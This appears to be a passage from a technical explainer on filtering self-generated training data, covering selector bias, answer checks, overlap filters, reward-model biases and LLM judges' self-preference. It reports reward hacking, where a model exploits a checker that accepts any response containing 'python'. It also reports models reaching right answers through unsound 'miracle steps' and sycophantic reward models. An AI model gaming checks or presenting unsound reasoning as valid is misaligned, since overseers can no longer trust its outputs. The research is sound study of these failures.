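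Yi and colleagues prove the general version for regression with any number of coefficients. If the number of kept samples grows without limit over the rounds, the model converges to the selector's center, regardless of the true coefficients. Without a selector, nothing pulls the model towards any particular point. Even a perfect selector needs several rounds, because each round moves the model only part of the way.

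A stricter selector moves the estimate to the same endpoint faster. In the example, halving the width of the range leaves 8% of the distance to the middle of the range after each round, and doubling it leaves 77%, but the estimate ends up in the middle either way. Making a biased selector stricter therefore makes the model reach the wrong estimate sooner.

These results require the selector's range to have both a lower and an upper limit. Yi and colleagues also prove that if the selector has only an upper limit, the estimate drifts downwards forever. A cap on length without a minimum is one-sided in this way, although a response cannot be shorter than zero words. Learned scores are often one-sided too, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated selection by a fixed score concentrates a model on the highest-scoring samples.

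### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image model initially trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, the model generated new digits, and a learned scorer kept the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images more closely match those of real ones. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images degraded severely.

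This scorer was trained on the 60,000 real images, so it had far more information about digits than the generator. Scorers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID. The experiment mostly shows that selection can transfer information from a scorer trained on more data to a generator trained on less.

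In related runs of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues also used a standard training loss to measure how well the model accounted for real test images. The loss fell for about 10 to 15 rounds and then rose, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all real images. FID continued to improve in the later rounds. The scorer gave high scores to sharp, realistic digits and tended to reject harder and less common ones, so the model improved on the qualities the scorer measured but got worse at covering the full range of handwriting.

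They also ran 15 rounds of news summarization with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Each round kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The filtered model's scores rose and then levelled off, while the unfiltered model's scores fluctuated around their starting value. This supports the prediction of early gains but provides little evidence about convergence to a wrong center, because the selector had the human summary of every article and used the same measure as the final test.

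### How much data to keep in each round

The table above assumes unlimited generated data. With finite data, each round adds new random error. In the earlier example, keeping 1,000 numbers per round adds about 0.0003 to the squared error each time. Later rounds remove nearly all of the error that early rounds added, but the last round's error remains, so running more rounds with a constant sample size never eliminates the error.

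Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Spend Wisely* that if the number of kept samples is the same every round, the final model has at least a one-in-four chance of missing the best possible reward by a fixed margin, no matter how many rounds it trains for. This margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples kept per round. Keeping more samples in later rounds removes it, and in the worst case exponential growth reaches a given reward with no more compute than slower growth.

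In an image-denoising task, they found that quality with a constant number of samples first rose as fast as with exponential growth, then levelled off and eventually declined, which is worse than a permanent gap. They attribute the decline to overfitting.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, keeping solutions with the correct final answer. The harder versions of the problems had one or two extra clauses. For the constant and linear schedules, this table shows the best of three settings in each column:

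| Samples kept per round | Standard problems | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Linear growth | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Exponential growth | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Exponential growth has a clear advantage only on problems with one extra clause, and some of that advantage may come from tuning, since Yang and colleagues chose the schedule after comparing several exponential ones. Exponential growth also doesn't fix a biased selector. Their theory measures success by the selector's reward, and its extension to noisy rewards covers only errors that average to zero. Combined with the results of Yi and colleagues, the theory implies that growing the dataset brings a model closer to the selector's center, even when that center is wrong.

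### Problems the model never solves

Even a perfect selector cannot keep a correct answer that the generator never writes. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ask how much outside help would solve this. In their procedure, the model attempts every prompt several times and a perfect check keeps the correct responses. Prompts that the model fails on every attempt go to an outside source, such as human annotators. That source only has to answer a fixed share β of them correctly, and nobody has to know which answers are correct.

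Each round then reduces the number of unsolved prompts by at least that share, so if β is 10%, no more than about 1% remain unsolved after 44 rounds. The wrong answers from the outside source do little harm because they carry a small fixed weight in the training data. Once a prompt has a correct answer, the model can reproduce it, and the copies pass the check and outweigh the mistakes.

Amin and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on 7,000 school mathematics problems. After five rounds the test accuracies were:

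| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% |
| All generated answers | 15.3% |
| Correct generated answers only | 37.1% |
| Correct generated answers plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% |
| Correct generated answers plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% |

One round of training on human-written solutions gave 36.9%. The outside source in this experiment was the original Gemma model, which had a fixed total number of attempts to spread over the problems it received. It returned correct answers for the problems where it had found any, so the answer check helped here too. On a smaller set of 374 programming tasks, outside answers improved results on the training tasks but made no clear difference on new ones.

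The theory makes two demanding assumptions besides the perfect check. The learner must reproduce its training data exactly, and the outside source must keep solving the same share of prompts even as the remaining ones get harder. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that annotators might solve the easiest prompts first and then stall. They argue that a steadily improving model would help, since people could correct its nearly right answers instead of starting from scratch.

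### From linear models to large ones

The breakdown point looks less demanding when training continues for several rounds. For an ideal learner, each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by φ/ψ. On the hard prompts in the example, where 5% of answers were correct, the learned scorer raises that share to 24% after one round, 66% after two and 92% after three. The selector only has to keep correct answers more often than wrong ones (φ > ψ).

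*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for reinforcement learning of language models. Wrong answers die out when φ − ψ is positive, stay equally common on average when it is zero, and take over when it is negative. Results from code generation experiments with random errors added to unit test results broadly matched this, but wrongly accepting bad programs did more damage than wrongly rejecting good ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with perfect tests scored 20.8. With φ − ψ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the tests mostly erred by rejecting good programs and 14.6 when they mostly erred by accepting bad ones.

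*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the prediction using the natural weaknesses of existing test suites. These suites passed some wrong programs but still distinguished correct programs from wrong ones on average. Wrong programs did not become more common during training in any of three model families.

Large models can cope with many random errors, but how many depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which puts φ − ψ at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%; it reached 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

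Systematic errors are a bigger problem for the theory, because φ and ψ are averages over all answers. In one set of arithmetic tasks, researchers altered the checker to accept any response containing the word "python". Accuracy after training fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. A model can find such a trigger even if it is rare at first, and the average from before training then does not predict the result. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

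The assumption of a single center also fits language poorly. Yi and colleagues assume one true set of coefficients but acknowledge that language may have no single true model. A selector can have an accurate center for final answers and a poor one for explanations. It can also not select for or against some trait at all, and that trait can then drift as it would without selection.

Finally, the theorems treat the selector's error rates as fixed, but these can change as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one model, checking answers without references, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot. If the checker kept 90% of correct answers in both cases, its breakdown point would fall from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than no selection. The stronger generator's data may still be mostly correct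 because it makes fewer mistakes, but the checker would add little to its accuracy.

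## Rule-based filters and what they miss

A program that compares a sample's answer with a known correct one rarely accepts a wrong answer, and it doesn't need to find subtle mistakes in a strong generator's work. However, it checks nothing else in the sample. Other rules check a sample's form or its agreement with other samples, and each kind of rule misses different problems.

### Form, result and agreement

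Rules about form check length, repetition, language and overlap with existing samples. They take little compute and need no reference answers, but they do not check whether the content is correct.

Rules that check results compare a final answer with a known one, run unit tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. Proof checkers are the strictest because they reject a proof with a faulty step even if its conclusion is true. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that the difficulty is translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language. If the translation is wrong, the checker may approve a valid proof of the wrong statement.

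The usual rule about agreement is a majority vote, which samples several answers to a question and keeps the responses that give the most common one. This needs no reference answer, but it is only partly a rule because what it keeps depends on the model's current answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time. The vote keeps only responses with that mistake, and a model that learned perfectly from them would make it every time. On hard problems, the most common answer is often wrong. After Singh and colleagues trained a large PaLM 2 model on competition mathematics, the most common of its 64 answers was correct on 48.8% of test problems, so a majority vote would have kept wrong answers on the rest.

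Many pipelines combine these rules. In *SeRL* (2025), a model writes its own instructions, and a filter drops those that overlap heavily with existing ones, have more than 150 words or fewer than three, or contain words such as "image" or "graph". To avoid questions that are too easy or too hard, the filter also drops instructions on which the model's answers agree almost completely or hardly at all.

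### Self-Instruct's overlap filter

Several of SeRL's rules go back to Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, who used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to produce its own training tasks:

1. They put 175 tasks written by people into a pool.
2. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and had it write new instructions.
3. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction.
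4. Rules removed instructions that were too long, too short, too similar to existing ones or about images, along with duplicate examples and outputs that merely repeated the input.
5. The remaining tasks joined the pool, and the procedure started again.

The similarity rule uses a score called ROUGE-L. Let L be the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and let a and b be the lengths of the two texts. The usual form of the score is:

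**ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + b)**

A new instruction entered the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

This produced 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained with human-written examples. An expert reviewed 200 of the generated tasks and found that the instruction made sense in 92%, but the output was acceptable in only 58%. Even flawed examples evidently taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, which it could barely do before. A model that already follows instructions would gain less from data in which two outputs in five are bad.

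### Keeping whatever gives the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) checked the model's answers instead. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed the hint from the prompt before adding the new reasoning to the training data. They then fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the loop until results levelled off.

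On a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, this method answered 68.8% correctly without hints and 72.5% with them, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly. Hints raised the share of training questions with a usable example from 69.7% to 86.7%. On school mathematics, they added examples for only 0.5% of the questions.

Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, drops the hints, which in early tests produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning, and samples more solutions instead. Each round sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. Repeating the process helped in mathematics, where three rounds reached 41.9% and a single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%. In programming, the second round lowered test scores even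 as training scores rose, which Singh and colleagues attributed to overfitting on the smaller set of problems.

A larger dataset can account for some of the gain in such loops. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, therefore kept the size fixed. They drew ten solutions per problem, discarded those with wrong answers, kept at most one per problem and trained on 2,000 of them, replacing the whole dataset every round. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 500 school mathematics problems:

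| Training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| One round | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| Two rounds | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| Three rounds | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| Four rounds | 57.6% | 83.2% |
| One round without the answer check | 45.1% | 71.6% |

The answer check made a large difference. Without it, the model improved slightly on single attempts but solved fewer problems when given 20 attempts at each. When the check was used, later rounds made the model more reliable but didn't extend the range of problems it could solve, and the last two gains were small for a test of 500 questions. Some of the first gain may have come from tidier output, because the test accepted an answer only if its formatting matched exactly.

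### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

All three of these loops assume that a right answer indicates sound reasoning. That assumption fails more often when it is easier to be right by luck. If 40% of a model's attempts at a five-choice question use sound reasoning and the rest are guesses, then out of 100 attempts the answer check keeps 40 sound ones and 12 lucky ones, so 23% of the kept data is unsound. On a harder question with only 5% sound attempts, it keeps 5 sound ones and 19 lucky ones, so 79% is unsound.

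Human annotators working with Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty, and that drawing more samples did not fix this. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports that 21 responses, or 5% of the total, combined a right answer with a wrong solution, which is easy to do when a problem asks whether something is possible. Mixtral-8x7B, the weakest model tested, gave four right answers, all with wrong solutions, while o1-preview, a much stronger model, gave 32 right answers, two of them with wrong solutions.

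A model can also reach a right answer through flawed reasoning without guessing. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a four-billion-parameter model rewarded only for right answers. Its flawed solutions to competition problems included dividing by a quantity that might be zero and checking a claim for one case before asserting it for all. They also included what the researchers call miracle steps, where the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it.

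To find out why the model gave correct answers with flawed solutions, researchers had it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws, most likely because the model had memorized some of the answers from earlier training. A large range of possible answers is therefore not enough to prevent correct answers with unsound solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a competition whose answers run from 0 to 999, the model gave at least one correct answer to about 58% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, but a sound solution to only 26.7%.

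Leading models of 2025 made such errors too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their own model had solved only by faulty reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also relied on faulty reasoning. Because the questions were selected this way, the rates are a poor guide to how often these models make such errors on ordinary questions.

Repeating the loop does not by itself remove solutions that reach the right answer by luck. An answer check gives them the same weight as sound solutions, so an ideal learner keeps producing both in the same proportion on the same questions. New questions do more to expose guessing, because a habit of guessing that worked on one question will usually fail on the next. However, Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues used the same training questions in every round.

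There are several partial remedies:

- **Avoid settings that produce lucky answers.** Zelikman and colleagues found that more random sampling led to many more right answers with wrong reasoning. In their addition tasks, the written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.
- **Grade the reasoning as well.** When Mang and colleagues trained with a model that graded each solution against criteria for that problem, miracle steps fell by 71%.
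- **Train a small classifier to judge solutions.** Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, trained one on 200 problems with known answers and used it to select 2,911 solutions to problems without them. The resulting model scored 30.1%, nearly as much as one trained on 3,000 known answers. The classifier's own labels came from matching answers, though, so it could learn to treat a lucky solution as a sound one.

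### Good samples in the wrong form

Rule-based filters also discard good work. An answer check rejects correct answers in unfamiliar notation and solutions that go wrong only at the end. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, GPT-4o and o1-preview each gave two solutions with the right idea but a wrong final answer.

Overlap rules compare words rather than meaning, so they reject some instructions that ask for something new and accept some that repeat an earlier request. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so Self-Instruct's filter would reject whichever came second. "Compose some verse on the ocean" asks for nearly the same thing as the first but scores only 0.17 against it, so it would pass. The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the pool grows, because each new instruction has to differ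 from every existing one, and the common ways of phrasing a request are eventually all taken.

*SeDi-Instruct* (2025) found that the similarity limit of 0.7 removed about half of all generated instructions, while a limit of 0.85 removed only about a fifth. Roughly 30% of the instructions therefore fell between the two limits, and the paper treats their overlap as slight enough to accept. It uses the looser limit and then arranges each training batch to keep similar instructions apart. For answer checks, the usual remedies are to add rules for more notations or to have a model recheck rejected answers, but neither helps with a solution that is correct up to its last line.

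### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Even a perfect answer check shifts the training data toward easy problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, eight attempts at each yield on average 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 kept solutions to the easy problem and 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 to the hard one, a ratio of 18 to 1. The chance that the hard problem gets no kept solutions is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

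*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used dataset of mathematics solutions from GPT-3.5. The hardest of five levels had the most problems in the original collection, but filtering kept no solution for 51.1% of them, and only 10.5% of the samples came from that level.

Repeating the process can make the imbalance worse, because problems the model has practised become even easier. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tracked five rounds of self-improvement in models that answer mathematics questions about images. Problems solved on every attempt took up a growing share of the data, and those solved on one attempt in four gradually dropped out. In one setting with 16 attempts per problem, the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the kept solutions and the hardest 1.5%. Using 16 attempts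 per problem instead of 4 made a model 3.89 points better after one round but 0.39 points worse after five.

Developers can cap the number of solutions per problem, spend more attempts on hard problems, or both. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which every problem gets two attempts, those still unsolved get ten more, and those that remain get another hundred. Tong and colleagues continued until each problem had 40 right answers, up to a maximum number of attempts. Applied to the two problems above, the average numbers are:

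| Method | Attempts, easy | Attempts, hard | Kept, easy | Kept, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all right answers | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Keep at most four | 8 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Keep at most one | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Add one attempt for every failure | 8.8 | 15.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 attempts, then 10, then 100 | 2.1 | 65 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Continue to 40 right answers | 44 | 800 | 40 | 40 |

A cap only removes data from easy problems and can't supply solutions to hard ones, which take many attempts. Tong and colleagues found that making this many attempts was feasible, because a seven-billion-parameter model could solve 90% of a set of competition problems at least once in little more than 100 attempts. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) supports using more questions and more answers per question, because its guaranteed improvement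 per round increases with both.

Guo and colleagues compared some of these remedies. They also tried repeating existing solutions until every solved problem had equal weight, and a guided method that restarts the model from intermediate steps of a correct solution. This table shows average accuracy after five rounds:

| Training data | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 attempts | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 attempts |
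|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right answers | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| At most four per problem | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Repeated to equal weight | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| One more attempt per failure | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Guided restarts | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

Only repetition and guided restarts helped in all four cases, and most gains were one or two points. Both methods need at least one correct solution to start from, so neither helps with problems the model never solves. Too much rebalancing can also hurt, as dropping every problem the model always solved gave a slightly lower average than no rebalancing. Singh and colleagues, who used a cap of ten, saw the largest improvements on medium and hard problems, so an uneven dataset does not necessarily prevent progress on hard problems.

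### When failing solutions taught more

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, found a case in which the loss of hard problems outweighed the benefit of correctness. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to competitive programming problems, and Ahmad and colleagues ran unit tests on them. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of the data:

| Solutions used | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
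|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Only those that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Only those that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The full set was larger than the other two, but the sets of passing and failing solutions were the same size, and training on the failing solutions gave a LiveCodeBench score 5.3 points higher. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the failing solutions covering harder problems. They did not compare passing and failing solutions to the same problems, so the experiment does not show that errors are harmless when difficulty is equal. They decided not to filter solutions by test results and prioritized a variety of problems instead.

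The *OpenCodeReasoning* data also came from a different model, DeepSeek-R1, which was much stronger than the one being trained. A long attempt by a stronger model can contain useful reasoning even if the final program fails. A model's own failed attempts contain less that is new to it, and the small model that Costello and colleagues trained gained much less in mathematics without the answer check. On programming problems, where it solved about 1%, filtering made no visible difference to its single-attempt results. For self-generated data, *OpenCodeReasoning* is a better reason to check which problems a test filter removes than to stop filtering.

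### Qualities without a rule

Rule-based filters can't reliably detect some qualities, such as rudeness or flattery, because a reply can have these qualities without using any banned phrase. Pipelines such as DeepSeek-R1's therefore use rules mainly for mathematics, code and similar tasks.

Answer checks have particular difficulty with honesty. A response that admits to not knowing never matches the reference answer, while a guess among five choices matches one time in five, so the kept data contains lucky guesses but no admissions of ignorance. A developer could add a rule that keeps some admissions on questions the model nearly always fails, but that rule would check only their wording.

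Training can improve or worsen a quality that the filter doesn't check. Zelikman and colleagues showed 20 people explanations that their model had written before and after training, for questions it answered correctly both times. They were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher, although the filter checked only the answers. Guo and colleagues instead saw reasoning get worse. Over five rounds, solutions to the hardest problems became 56.5% shorter, ending at 136 tokens on average, and some responses in the data gave an answer with no reasoning. In a version where the model also corrected its own mistakes, discarding responses without reasoning raised average accuracy from 42.9 to 44.2.

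That repair was possible because missing reasoning is easy to detect by length. To judge tone, helpfulness or clarity, developers need either human readers or a scorer trained on human judgments.

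## Learned scorers and their known biases

The human judgments used to train a reward model are usually comparisons, because people struggle to give essays consistent marks out of ten but can usually say which of two they prefer.

### From comparisons to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used HH-RLHF, a public collection of 112,000 examples. In one of them, a user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The chosen response suggests praising her cooking and acknowledging the work behind a meal. The rejected one only asks vaguely whether the user has considered creating "more harmonious interactions".

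The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that response A beats response B:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))**

Equal scores give the chosen response a 50% probability of beating the rejected one, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimizes −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the pairs the model gets wrong have the most influence on training.

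Only the difference between the two scores in a pair matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so training does little to make scores comparable across prompts. This is a reason to keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt instead of the highest-scoring responses overall.

A comparison records which response won but not why. The chosen response about cooking is longer, more specific and warmer than the rejected one, and any of these traits may have mattered. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of all comparisons. A reward model that measured only length would minimize its loss by scoring the longer response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and it would pick the winner 60% of the time. In HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are about 7% longer on average. Dong and colleagues' reward model picked the chosen response in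 75% of held-out pairs, but we cannot tell from that accuracy which traits it relied on.

### Scores, written judgments and verdicts

A reward model outputs only a score, while a language model acting as a judge can write out its reasoning before it gives a grade. This takes more computing time, but developers can read the reasoning and change the judging instructions without retraining the judge. The grade can be wrong even when the reasoning is plausible.

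A classifier that outputs only a verdict is simpler. Kato and colleagues trained a language model to read a question and a solution and output the word "true" or "false". Its training examples were labeled right or wrong instead of being compared with each other, so its output has a fixed meaning. The probabilities it assigns to the two words also indicate how confident it is, so developers can discard uncertain cases.

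### RAFT and ReST

RAFT, short for "reward ranked fine-tuning", was an early method for selecting self-generated data with a reward model. Dong and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, which they had already fine-tuned on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. Each round had three steps:

1. The model wrote K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, with K set to 8, 16 or 32.
2. The reward model scored them, and the best response to each prompt went into the training set.
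3. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the current model on those 2,048 responses.

They repeated this until the average score stopped rising, which took 15 to 18 rounds for K = 8 and 10 to 12 for the larger values of K. The average score on new prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32, so each doubling of the number of responses added little.

The chosen responses in the dataset averaged only 1.87. The trained model may have written better responses than those, or it may have learned to write what the reward model overrates, and we can't tell which from the scores. Human raters provided some independent evidence on 100 prompts. They preferred the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties. Against the two models trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the K = 32 model won 66 to 14 and 44 to 32. So stronger selection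 still seems to have improved the responses at this scale.

ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), also from 2023, separates generation from training. As *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes it, a "Grow" step generates a large dataset, and several "Improve" steps then reuse it, which saves computing time. ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues used with answer checks, is a simplified version with a pass-or-fail reward.

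### Five reward models tested for bias

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard ranking. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and gave each reward model a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, about 171 and 184 words. They then replaced the correct solution with a wordier version of itself, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher:

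| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect responses when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% comes from length alone. The newer models have the opposite bias, probably because their developers overcorrected for a preference for long responses when curating the training data. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the wordy versions and may have added mistakes, so part of the drop could be legitimate.

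The other tests followed the same pattern of changing one trait and holding the content fixed:

- **Overconfidence.** Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. The share of comparisons with a wrong answer that the correct one won fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time.
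- **Sycophancy.** They kept only the questions that a reward model got right and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
- **Answer order.** They moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions. On mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. DeBERTa favored the last option, and the newer models tended to favor the first over the last.
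- **Model style.** They measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of ten particular language models, then correlated this with the scores. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size for individual language models. Some were positive and some negative.

A reward model, unlike an answer check, could in principle encourage honesty by scoring admissions of ignorance above wrong guesses, but these five mostly rewarded confident wording over hedging, even when the answer was wrong.

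Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases without retraining. A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. They averaged these lists over examples with a trait, such as wordiness, and subtracted the average over examples without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents the trait. They then removed that direction from every response:

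**h_new = h − (p · h) p**

This nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging and reduced the length bias, as the table shows, but it reduced the order bias in only some of the models. Removing all three directions at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to math problems, the length correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

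The method failed for sycophancy. Making the reward models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them agree less with right ones, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement share much of their internal representation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that rejection sampling amplified sycophancy too. Fein and colleagues measured only the reward models, not models trained on their choices, so their results do not show how much of each bias would be passed on.

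### Judges and their own text

Judges have many of the same biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists earlier findings that their verdicts depend on the responses' order, length and sentiment. Developers can reduce the effect of order by running every comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time. A reward model that scores each response separately does not have this problem, although it can still be sensitive to the order of options within the text.

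Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own output, is a particular concern when a model selects its own training data. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on questions with definite answers, such as whether a program passes a given unit test. For outputs that failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own work and that of unrelated models. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing work as that of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models.

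A judge's errors can look like self-preference. When a judge's own response is wrong, the question tends to be one it finds difficult, so it may vote for that response because it cannot tell which response is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship makes no difference.

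By this measure, difficulty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and half of the results lost statistical significance. In one test of open-ended answers, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was guessing, giving inferior responses a 49.8% chance of being better whether it or another model had written them. The 32-billion-parameter version gave its own inferior responses only a 22.3% chance, but this was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior responses. Larger judges in this family made fewer such mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes depended on who wrote the response.

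Pombal and colleagues report that the bias also persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality. The effect is therefore most likely real but smaller, and it varies widely between judges. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38% lower. Judges can also favor related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen showed a preference for the related model's output.

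Asking judges to reason more does not reliably reduce the bias. Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that reasoning step by step before voting helps, and Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction with greater reasoning effort on one of their benchmarks. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The effect of a judge's bias depends on how the selector uses the grades. If one model wrote all the candidates and the judge adds the same bonus to each, the ranking stays the same. Selection by a pass mark is more vulnerable because the bonus lifts more wrong answers above the mark. Developers who estimate a judge's breakdown point should therefore measure its error rates on the generator's own output, since rates measured on other models' text may be too low.

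### How far best-of-n selection can move a model

Any bias in a scorer affects the data more as selection gets stronger. The usual measure of how far selection moves a distribution is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p_new/p_old) over samples from the new distribution. It is zero if the distribution has not changed. A short calculation gives a limit on this divergence for best-of-n selection.

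A response's quantile u is the probability that a random response from the generator to the same prompt scores lower. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its probability density is n·u^(n−1). The highest-scoring responses therefore become almost n times as likely as in a single draw, and the lowest-scoring ones almost disappear.

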